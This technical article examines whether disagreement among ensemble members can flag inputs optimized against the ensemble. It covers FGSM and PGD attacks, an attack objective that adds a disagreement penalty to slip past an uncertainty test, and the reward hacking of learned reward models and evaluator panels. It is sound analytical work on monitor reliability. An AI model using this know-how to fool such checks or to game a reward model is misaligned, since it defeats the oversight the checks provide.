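# Whether ensemble disagreement can flag inputs optimized against the ensemble

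## What ensemble disagreement measures and what an optimizer does to it

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models, called members, trained for the same task. Engineers build ensembles partly because the average of several predictions tends to be more accurate than a single one, and partly to see where the members disagree. Disagreement is the spread of the members' outputs on one input. Large disagreement is a warning that the training data did not determine the answer for that input, so a user may prefer to discard the prediction or pass the case to a person.

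Much of the evidence for this warning comes from inputs that weren't chosen for their effect on the models, such as ordinary test images or pictures of a kind absent from the training data. An optimized input comes from a search for inputs that make the models respond in a chosen way, such as by giving a high score. The searcher may be an attacker, but a chemist looking for a molecule with high predicted potency runs the same kind of search, and so does a developer who trains a language model to score well under a learned reward model. If the search targets the whole ensemble, it's not obvious that the members will still disagree about what it finds.

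### How an ensemble is made

The most common method is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks of one architecture on the whole training set, varying only the random initial weights and data order. They recommended five networks as a default. They found that giving each network its own random resample of the data made performance worse (a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples). According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), deep ensembles are still widely regarded as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty estimation. The method has hardly changed. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which sorts real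 astronomical detections from spurious ones, uses networks that differ only in their random initial weights and measures disagreement as the standard deviation of their probabilities.

Dropout sampling needs only one trained network, so it takes less compute than training several. It switches off a random part of the network's units for each prediction, and each resulting version of the network counts as an ensemble member.

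Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the network's weights (the prior), update it on the training data to get the posterior, and draw members from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method, comes closest to the true posterior of a neural network. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) notes that in practice HMC only works for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Dropout sampling can be interpreted as a rough approximation to the same posterior.

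Because these methods vary different things, disagreement means something slightly different in each. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) split epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right as opposed to noise in the data, into a part that comes from the random seed and a part that comes from the particular data sample. They estimated both parts by retraining ensembles on randomly reweighted copies of the training set, for four tasks covering natural images, skin lesions and news articles. The data part was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. So on these tasks, its disagreement covers the larger share of what their estimator measures. Their proof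 that the estimator is correct assumes that the model class contains the truth, which they concede is tenuous for deep networks. Anything the seeds have in common, such as the architecture or a systematic mistake in the labels, doesn't contribute to the disagreement.

### How to compute disagreement

When each of M members gives a numerical score fₘ(x), and f̄(x) is the mean of those scores, the disagreement is their variance:

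D(x) = (1/M) · Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

or its square root, the standard deviation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this definition for a panel of automated judges. An error that is the same in every member moves the mean exactly as far as it moves each score, so it cancels out of the formula.

Classifiers give a probability for each class, and here the usual measure rests on entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. Average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the result. This is the total uncertainty, and it mixes epistemic uncertainty with noise in the data. Then take the entropy of each member's own prediction and average those entropies. The difference is the disagreement:

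disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members

Suppose there are two members and two classes. If both members give 50/50, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the average member entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one member gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives the second class a probability of 1, the average prediction is still 50/50 and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

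Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, identify this difference as the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which is roughly how much one would learn about which model is right from seeing the true label. They also show that the variance of the members' probabilities is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. This helps explain why the variance, which is simpler, often works about as well.

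Entropies are never negative, so disagreement can't exceed total uncertainty. If an attack pushes the average prediction to 99% for one of two classes, total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, and disagreement can be no higher. As Smith and Gal point out, an attack designed only to produce a confident wrong answer also lowers the maximum possible disagreement.

### Why disagreement should rise on unfamiliar inputs

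Training pushes every ensemble member towards the same labels on the training data. Away from that data, nothing makes the members agree, so random differences between them can show up in their outputs.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) give the clearest example in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data carry no information about the weight and its posterior is identical to its prior. Each posterior sample therefore has a random value for that weight, and the samples respond differently to an image whose corner pixels are lit. Izmailov and colleagues prove this more generally, for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, and they found the predicted pattern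 in the weights of networks sampled with HMC.

The same analysis suggests that whether disagreement rises on a given kind of unfamiliar input depends on details of training that have little to do with how unfamiliar the input is. Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pulls the useless corner weights to zero. Networks trained this way all ignore the corner pixels, so lighting up those pixels doesn't make them disagree. Without the penalty, the weights keep their random initial values, which differ between networks, so the networks can disagree.

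Still, disagreement is often useful on inputs that nobody optimized. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST digits and tested them on images of letters. Total uncertainty was higher on the letters, and more so with larger ensembles. Their evidence on disagreement itself is qualitative: it was higher for letters that looked unlike digits, and lowest for the letter "I", which looks like a 1. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested disagreement among models that simulate users' responses. For estimates of differences, as opposed to absolute levels, disagreement separated invalid estimates from valid ones with an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one; 0.5 would be guessing.) The entropy of the ensemble's responses had an AUC of only 0.65. Yet 58% of the error variance in that work was common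 to all the simulators. Disagreement can therefore be a fairly good warning on natural inputs while missing more than half of the error, and a search may find exactly the errors it misses.

### How an optimizer searches for an input

An adversarial example is an optimized input that lies close to a natural one and makes a model err. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum distance allowed between the two inputs. For images, distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets the attack change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

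Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the model's loss, which is large when the prediction for input x is far from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Such small changes suffice mostly because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by ε·m·n, which can be large for an image with many pixels even when ε is tiny.

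Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget. For the per-pixel budget this just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were nearly the same each time. They conjectured that no attack limited to gradients does much better. Their evidence concerns the loss of single networks, so it may not carry over to a search that must also keep several members in agreement.

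Both methods work for any differentiable objective. Replace the loss with a predicted score and drop the requirement to stay near a natural input, and PGD becomes a design search. What matters for disagreement is which members enter the objective, and there are four cases to keep apart:

- **One member.** The search raises the loss or score of a single model and ignores the rest.
- **The average.** The search raises the loss or score of the ensemble's combined prediction. For classifiers, Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions first and then taking the gradient of the loss, since averaging the members' separate gradients usually gives a weaker attack.
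- **The average minus a disagreement penalty.** The search raises f̄(x) − λ·(standard deviation at x), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. An attacker adds the penalty to slip past a disagreement test. A designer adds the very same term in the hope of staying where the predictions are reliable.
- **Some members, with others held out.** The search can neither query the held-out members nor take their gradients, and they serve as a check on what it finds.

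The first two cases can produce similar error rates. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve networks and got an error rate of 91.1% when they targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when they targeted one member. But error rates do not measure disagreement among the members, which can differ completely between the two attacks.

### A three-member example

Suppose the true value of an input is its first feature, x₁. Three members learned to predict it from data in which two further features, x₂ and x₃, were always zero, like the corner pixels of MNIST. The members are

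x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃, with a = 1, 0 and −1

On the training data all three are exactly right, so their disagreement is zero. Suppose we start from an input with all features at zero and move it a straight-line distance of 3.

| Where the step goes | Scores of the three members | Standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along x₃ only | 3.00, 0.00, −3.00 | 2.45 | 0.00 |
| Where the first member rises fastest | 5.20, 3.46, 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
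| Where the average rises fastest | 4.24, 4.24, 4.24 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

The shift along x₃ represents an unfamiliar input found without a search. The first member has the same slope in all three features, so the best step against it moves each feature by 3/√3 = 1.73. The values of a cancel in the average of the three members, leaving x₁ + x₂, so the best step against the average moves x₁ and x₂ by 3/√2 = 2.12 each.

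A test that flags any standard deviation above 1 catches the shift along x₃ and the attack on the first member. It misses the attack on the average, where the ensemble's mean is furthest from the truth (2.12 too high, against 1.73 for the attack on the first member). A stricter threshold would not help, because the standard deviation under this attack is zero, the same as on the members' own training data. The best step leaves x₃ unchanged, even though the objective does not penalize disagreement, because moving along x₃ uses up distance without raising the average.

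A disagreement penalty changes nothing here because the members already agree. It does have an effect when the members are less symmetrical. With a = 1, 0.5 and 0, the attack on the average gives scores of 5.00, 4.50 and 4.00, with a deviation of 0.41. Any penalty weight λ above about 1.22 brings the search back to a score of 4.24 from all three members, with zero deviation. This lowers the average score by 0.26, or about 6%.

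Held-out members are better at flagging optimized inputs, but their scores can also be too high. In the earlier example with a = 1, 0 and −1, if the search optimizes against the average of the first two members and the third is held out, the attacked members score 5 and 4, the held-out member scores 3, and the truth is 2. The gap between the held-out score of 3 and the attacked average of 4.5 is a reasonable warning. But the held-out score is still 1 too high, because it also rises with x₂.

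An optimizer can make ensemble members agree on a wrong score even if they have no error in common, such as the shared slope on x₂. Independent draws from a prior would not all give that slope a value of 1, so a shared slope needs a common cause, such as the architecture or the data. But suppose the three members are x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₁ + x₄, so that each has a different error. The attack on their average moves x₁ by 2.60 and each of the other features by 0.87. All three members score 3.46, while the true value is 2.60. The deviation is again zero, because the attack has triggered each member's error by the same amount. With unequal slopes, some spread would remain. A held-out fourth member, x₁ + x₅, scores 2.60, which is correct. A held-out member therefore reveals errors that the search built from the individual errors of the attacked members, but not errors that it shares with them.

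Real networks are not linear, so the example above supports only limited conclusions about them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones. A long step may therefore make the members' predictions diverge in ways that the arithmetic above leaves out. PGD can correct for some of this by recomputing the gradient at each step, but only experiments can show how much agreement an attack on a real ensemble achieves.

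### What counts as flagging an optimized input

The same disagreement test on the same three members caught or missed optimized inputs depending on the objective. A claim about whether disagreement catches such inputs therefore needs to specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses to classify attacks on machine-learning systems. The goal is the objective, including any penalty on disagreement. The capabilities include the budget, the number of steps and whether the search has access to gradients or only outputs. The knowledge covers which members the search can access and whether its designer knows about the disagreement test.

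Feng and colleagues describe the usual rule, under which a system predicts when its uncertainty is at or below a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. An input is flagged if the system abstains on it. A sensible way to set τ is to decide what share of ordinary inputs one is willing to reject, say 5%, and choose the threshold that rejects that share. An optimized input is then flagged only if its disagreement is higher than that of nearly all ordinary inputs, so a small rise during the search is not enough by itself.

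Disagreement may even fall when an input is optimized against the ensemble. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered both its accuracy and its total uncertainty on most of 16 datasets, which would make the attacked images look safer than the originals. But *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that lowering a Bayesian network's uncertainty was harder than raising it, so an attacker may not succeed.

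Each piece of evidence should therefore be judged by how often disagreement on the inputs an optimizer finds exceeds a threshold that ordinary inputs rarely exceed. The optimizer's objective, budget, and access to the ensemble members and the test should be stated.

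## When disagreement is guaranteed to catch a wrong prediction

In the three-member example above, the attack on the average succeeded because no member was the true function, x₁. If the true function had also been a member, it would have scored 2.12 on the attacked input while the others scored 4.24, so the members would have disagreed.

In theory, an ensemble can include the true function without anyone knowing which function that is, by keeping every candidate that might be it. In learning theory, a candidate function is called a hypothesis, and the set of all candidates is called a class. The version space is the set of all hypotheses in the class that fit the training data. If the class contains the true function and every training label is correct, the true function fits the data, so it is in the version space. Any hypothesis that gives a wrong answer then disagrees with the true function.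 So if every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer, that answer is correct, no matter who chose the input or how long they searched for it.

### A threshold example

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis has a threshold t, giving label 1 to inputs at or above t and label 0 to inputs below it. The training data are an input of 0.2 with label 0 and an input of 0.6 with label 1. The version space then contains every threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.6. All of these thresholds correctly give label 0 to inputs at or below 0.2 and label 1 to inputs at or above 0.6. For any input between 0.2 and 0.6, some of them give label 0 and others give label 1. An adversary can choose such an input to make the learner abstain, but can't find one that every threshold in the version space labels incorrectly.

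Now keep only five of these thresholds, at 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45, and let the true threshold be 0.55. All five fit the training data perfectly. For every input from 0.45 up to 0.55, such as 0.5, all five give label 1, but the correct label is 0. The members disagree only between 0.41 and 0.45, so disagreement misses most of the range where they make mistakes.

Spreading the members out helps, but random spreading isn't enough. If we draw five thresholds uniformly from (0.2, 0.6], the chance that all five are wrong at 0.5 is (0.3/0.4)⁵, or about 24%. An adversary who can see the members can pick any input between the highest member and the truth, which works whenever all five members are below 0.55. This happens about 51% of the time. Two deliberately chosen members, one just above 0.2 and the other at 0.6, disagree on nearly every input where any two hypotheses in the version space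 disagree. So a small ensemble can be enough if its members span the version space, but such members are much harder to find in more complicated classes.

### The cost of abstaining at every disagreement

A learner that predicts only when the version space is unanimous never makes a mistake, but it may abstain on ordinary inputs. For thresholds, it rarely does. A new input from the same distribution as the earlier ones falls in the region of disagreement only if it is closer to the true threshold than any earlier input on the same side. Heinzler (2025), in the master's thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, puts the probability of this at no more than 2/i for the i-th ordinary input, so the learner is expected to abstain on fewer than 20 of 10,000 ordinary inputs.

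The same rule can be useless for intervals. Suppose each hypothesis gives label 1 inside one interval and 0 elsewhere, and all the training labels are 0. Any new input might lie inside a tiny interval of 1s that contains no training inputs, so the learner abstains on all new inputs. Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this can happen even when the test inputs come from the training distribution.

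*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) cites a general criterion called the star number. This is the size s of the largest set of inputs where, for each input, some hypothesis differs from a fixed base hypothesis on that input and no other in the set. If the star number is finite, the learner abstains on at most about s·log T of T ordinary inputs. If it is infinite, a learner that makes no mistakes cannot guarantee that its share of abstentions shrinks over time. The star number is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals and most classes of interest, so a useful guarantee for those classes has to allow some wrong predictions.

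### Searching for a dissenter in a batch of inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such guarantee for a wide range of classes. Its bounds depend on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a class is. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class's hypotheses can label in every possible way. For thresholds d is 1, and for intervals it is 2.

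The learner first trains a classifier h on n labeled examples. Nature draws n test inputs from the same distribution, and an adversary who knows h, the truth and the learner's algorithm replaces as many of them as it likes with inputs of its choice. Only then does the learner see the test inputs, without labels, and decide which to reject. The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Search the class for a hypothesis c that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
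2. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject the inputs on which they differ and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop, and use h to predict the labels of the inputs that remain.

To find c, Rejectron builds an artificial training set with n + 1 copies of each training example, labeled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, labeled with the opposite of h's label. A classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on this set is the dissenter needed in step 1. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

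Rejectron limits wrong predictions because the true classifier is among those its search can choose to disagree with h. The true classifier agrees with h on all the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining inputs, the search could find the true classifier and would not stop. Rejectron also limits needless rejections because it never rejects a training example. The original test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it is unlikely to reject many of them either.

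If the truth is in the class and the labels are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ both the share of wrong predictions and the share of original test inputs rejected are at most

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

for every set of test inputs the adversary could choose. For intervals, with 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.7%. Ordinary learning theory, in which test inputs come from the training distribution, gives an error that shrinks in proportion to d/n up to logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in their setting no algorithm can do better than the slower √(d/n) rate for every class.

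In the threshold example, an adversary facing the classifier with threshold 0.43 might fill the test set with copies of 0.5. Rejectron would find a threshold such as 0.55, which fits both training labels and disagrees with the classifier on every copy, and would reject them all. The five-member ensemble can't do this because its developer chose the members before the attack, while Rejectron searches all the hypotheses in the class after it.

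The guarantee still allows some errors. 2.7% of 100,000 test inputs is about 2,700 wrong predictions. That may be tolerable for a spam filter, but a chemist who searches a million molecules and makes only the best one could pick one that the classifier got wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and added thousands of nearly identical copies to the test set. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain on uncertain inputs, failed on these copies because its rejection rule was fixed before it received them. A simpler relative of Rejectron, which trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept errors and needless rejections low. This result supports using unlabeled test inputs, but the experiment did not test the search for dissenters.

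Kalai and Kanade assign a loss of 1 to each wrong prediction and a fixed loss α to each abstention. Their algorithm chooses abstention probabilities that minimize the worst-case average loss over all hypotheses in the version space. With the earlier version space (0.2, 0.6], a classifier with threshold 0.4 could be wrong on either of the test inputs 0.3 and 0.5, but no single true threshold makes it wrong on both. Predicting on both therefore gives an average loss of at most 0.5. If α is 0.6, abstaining on both gives a higher average loss of 0.6, although a learner that considered each input separately would abstain.

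With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost is at most

α · (share of test inputs the adversary changed) + (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

For intervals and 100,000 examples, the second term is about 0.07%. If the adversary changed 10% of the inputs and α is 0.1, the first term adds 1%. The faster rate doesn't contradict the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, because Kalai and Kanade limit a combined cost rather than errors and needless rejections separately. Kalai and Kanade also prove a version for numerical scores, which are closer to what a reward model or potency predictor produces. This version assumes that the true score is, on average, a linear function of the input, and its error term shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

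### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must decide on each input before seeing the next. Goel and colleagues study this setting with an adversary that, in each round, either injects an input of its choice or lets one be drawn from the clean distribution. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the correct label, but it is never told which inputs were injected. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was clean.

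Goel and colleagues explain why a learner that knows the clean distribution still can't rely on a finite set of hypotheses that includes a close match for every hypothesis in the class. A close match rarely differs from the truth on clean inputs, but it may differ on every injected one. After a few injections, every hypothesis in the set may conflict with the labels. An ordinary ensemble has the same weakness, since even one that represents its class well on natural data may represent it badly on optimized inputs.

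Their algorithm keeps the whole version space and tracks the probability that it shatters k random clean inputs. For k = 1, this is the probability that some of the remaining hypotheses disagree on a random clean input. The algorithm starts with k = d and reduces k as the version space shrinks. For each new input, it computes what the shattering probability would become under each label, 0 or 1. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake reduces the probability by at least 40%. This limits the number of mistakes, however many inputs the adversary injects. Abstentions on clean inputs are rare because they require many sets of k inputs to be shattered under both labels. Adding the new input to such a set gives k + 1 shattered inputs, which is already unlikely by the time the algorithm reaches k.

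*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved the bounds by combining all values of k into one weighted sum. The table gives the main results for T rounds, which all assume that the labels are correct and that the class contains the true function.

| Result | Class | Clean distribution | Wrong predictions | Abstentions on clean inputs |
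|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Thresholds | Unknown | 0 | 2 log T |
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension d | Known | d² log T | 6d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | VC dimension d | Known | Order of d log T | 2 |
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1 | Unknown | Order of √(T log T) | Order of √(T log T) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | VC dimension d | Unknown; injections planned in advance | Order of Tᵃ | Order of d·T¹⁻ᵃ |

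In the last row, the learner can choose any a from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The abstention figures are expected values.

Knowing the clean distribution makes a large difference. For a class of VC dimension 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the bound of Blanchard and colleagues allows 48 wrong predictions and 2 expected abstentions on clean inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that, without that knowledge, one class of VC dimension 1 forces total errors on the order of √T, or about 1,000.

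The guarantee in the last row of the table also requires the adversary to choose all its injected inputs before the first round. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), which gave the first guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension with an unknown distribution, needed the same restriction. An optimizer that adjusts its next input after seeing the learner's response violates this restriction. Against such an adversary, both works have guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

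### Mistakes in the training labels

A single wrong label can remove the correct hypothesis from the version space. Suppose the true threshold is 0.55 and the training data include a mistaken label of 1 at input 0.5. The remaining thresholds are then (0.2, 0.5], and they all give the same wrong label to every input from 0.5 up to 0.55, so disagreement cannot flag these errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best hypothesis in the class still has an error rate of up to η on both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee that the rates of errors and needless rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. They obtain better results when each label is wrong with a probability below one half, but need many additional examples from the training distribution.

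Heinzler studies thresholds when the learner knows the clean distribution and each label is flipped at random with probability η. Since any one label may be wrong, her algorithm waits until M labeled inputs have fallen in the middle third of the region of disagreement, then discards thresholds that make clearly more errors on them than the best one. It uses only the middle third because an adversary could otherwise bunch its inputs where they reveal little. Each update very probably shrinks the region by at least a third.

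The expected number of wrong predictions is at most 1, and expected abstentions on clean inputs grow only as log² T, but the constants are large. With 10% of labels flipped, the upper bound is about 5,600 abstentions in 10,000 rounds, compared with fewer than 20 when the labels are correct. In a million rounds, the bound falls to about 3% of inputs. The algorithm may abstain less than these bounds in practice.

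### Bayesian versions

A posterior gives each hypothesis a weight instead of keeping or discarding it. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an idealized Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Its predictions must not change under any transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged, and it must be uncertain about every input far from the training examples and all their transformed copies. The proof also assumes that the network's output is continuous and that no training input has both labels.

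A continuous output can't switch from one confident prediction to another while the input stays close to a training example or one of its transformed copies. Farther away, the second condition rules out confident predictions. The first condition ensures that the model doesn't reject too many inputs. Gal and Smith's example is two concentric spheres, each with its own label. If rotating an input doesn't change the model's output, one training point on each sphere is enough to classify both spheres correctly.

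For inputs far from the data, the second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith tested the idea using HMC on synthetic digit images whose true density they could calculate. Uncertainty varied with density as they predicted, and adversarial images had low density. But they also found regions where the uncertainty of dropout networks was too low, and built an attack that exploits them.

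Two other results use the worst case over plausible hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that keeps just enough of the most probable models of its environment to cover a chosen share of the posterior. It then picks the policy with the best expected reward under the least favorable of those models, or defers to a mentor. Given assumptions about its model class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause kinds of events that have never happened before. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes bounding the true probability of harm by searching for a hypothesis that is plausible given the data but predicts a high risk. A guardrail could then block actions for which this bound is too high.

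Such a rule works only if the truth stays among the plausible hypotheses. The truth's posterior probability equals its prior probability p divided by a ratio. The ratio's numerator is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses gave the observed data, and its denominator is the probability that the truth gave the same data. This ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior never drops below δ·p. This holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, as long as the labels follow the truth.

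With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the lower limit is 0.0005. To be sure of including the truth, the worst-case rule has to cover every hypothesis with at least that much posterior weight, and there could be 2,000. Five random draws from the posterior would include a particular hypothesis of weight 0.0005 only about 0.25% of the time. A small Bayesian ensemble therefore doesn't have the guarantee, even if its draws come from the exact posterior.

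### Whether a trained ensemble meets the assumptions

These theorems show what a learner with certain resources can do, not what a trained ensemble does. To get the same guarantee, a deep ensemble of five networks would need the true function in its hypothesis class, members that cover the version space, and some way to find a hypothesis that disagrees when one exists.

**The class must contain the true function.** Otherwise, even keeping every hypothesis that fits the training data doesn't guarantee that disagreement will catch a wrong prediction. Suppose the true label is 1 only between 0.5 and 0.8, and the learner considers only thresholds. With the same two training examples as before, every threshold that fits gives label 1 at input 0.9, where the correct label is 0. A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but the hypotheses in its version space also disagree on more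 inputs. If the class contains every possible function, they disagree on every input outside the training set. Large neural networks are close to this extreme. A network that can fit any labelling of its n training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n, so Rejectron's bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

**No plausible hypothesis is missing.** Five training runs return five hypotheses that fit the data. Random initial weights produce some variety, but training doesn't search for the hypotheses that differ most from those already found. The networks can all fit the training data and still err in the same direction, like the five thresholds between 0.41 and 0.45. More networks help only if they reach parts of the version space that the first five missed.

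**The search for a dissenter succeeds.** Rejectron and the classification algorithm of Kalai and Kanade both rely on a subroutine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any set of labeled examples. Kalai and Kanade note that this problem is NP-hard even for some simple classes, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. A developer could instead train another network to agree with the ensemble on the training data and disagree on a suspicious input. Success would be a good reason to abstain, but failure wouldn't show that the prediction is right, because gradient descent may have missed a dissenter.

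## Why agreement cannot certify an optimized input

A handful of trained networks doesn't cover the version space, so the members can agree and all be wrong. A short calculation shows that only the part of their error that differs between members causes disagreement. A search for high scores can therefore exploit the error they share without increasing disagreement.

### Which errors cause disagreement

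Write each member's score for an input x as the true value q(x) plus that member's error:

fₘ(x) = q(x) + eₘ(x)

The average score is then f̄(x) = q(x) + ē(x), where ē is the mean of the members' errors. Subtracting the average from a member's score removes the true value and leaves eₘ − ē. The disagreement is therefore

D(x) = (1/M) · Σₘ (eₘ(x) − ē(x))²

The mean error ē, which is how far the ensemble's score is from the truth, has no effect on D.

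For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. So on every input

average of the members' squared errors = ē² + D

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this identity to many other measures of error and shows that disagreement is subtracted from the other terms in the ensemble's error. If the members' own errors stay the same size, more disagreement means a more accurate average. In the earlier example with three linear members, the attack on the first member gives the members an average squared error of 5.0, of which 3.0 is error in the ensemble's average and 2.0 is disagreement. The attack on the average gives only 4.5, but all of it is error in the ensemble's average.

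The preprint *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* applies this split to a whole distribution of candidate inputs. Suppose each member's error averages zero over the candidates and has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of ē is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by M². There are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

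variance of ē = σ² · (1/M + ρ(M − 1)/M)

The members' squared errors average σ², so the expected disagreement is whatever remains:

expected D = σ² · (1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M

With four members, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the average's error has a variance of 0.625 and the expected disagreement is 0.375.

When ρ is positive, we can treat each member's error as the sum of a shared error with variance ρσ² and an independent error with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the independent errors but not the shared one, so the variance of the average error in this example never falls below 0.5, however many members we add.

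The effective number of members expresses the same limit. It is the number of members with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The four members in the example are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of extra members can raise this above 1/ρ = 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels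 were wrong even though nobody had optimized the items. Nine independent judges with similar accuracy would have been wrong on less than 0.1% of such items. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings, since the annotators themselves often disagreed.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Calculating the variance of ē requires ρ, and estimating ρ requires the true values. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the scores can't replace them. Take any function h of the input, add it to the true value, and subtract it from every member's error:

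q′(x) = q(x) + h(x)  and  e′ₘ(x) = eₘ(x) − h(x)

Each member's score is now q + h + eₘ − h, which is still fₘ. Every score on every input is the same as before, and so is the disagreement, along with any other statistic that depends only on the scores. But the ensemble's error has changed from ē to ē − h. If h = ē, the ensemble is exactly right. If h = −ē, it is twice as wrong as it was. (The preprint requires h to average zero over the candidates, so that the errors still do too. Both of these choices meet that condition.)

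In the three-member example, h could be the second feature, x₂. If the true value is x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁, the members' score of 4.24 under the attack on the average is correct rather than too high. The training data fit both possibilities, and the members' scores are the same in both. Adding a thousand members with the same slope on x₂ would not help distinguish the two possibilities.

Ruling out such an h requires either an assumption about the truth or evidence from outside the ensemble. The version-space guarantees rely on the assumption that the class contains the truth. Outside evidence means true values for at least some inputs, such as laboratory measurements or exact checks of answers.

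The proof doesn't rule out a correlation between disagreement and shared error in practice. Both may grow as inputs become less like the training data, and a developer can measure the correlation on inputs with known answers. But a correlation measured on ordinary inputs may not hold for the inputs that a search finds.

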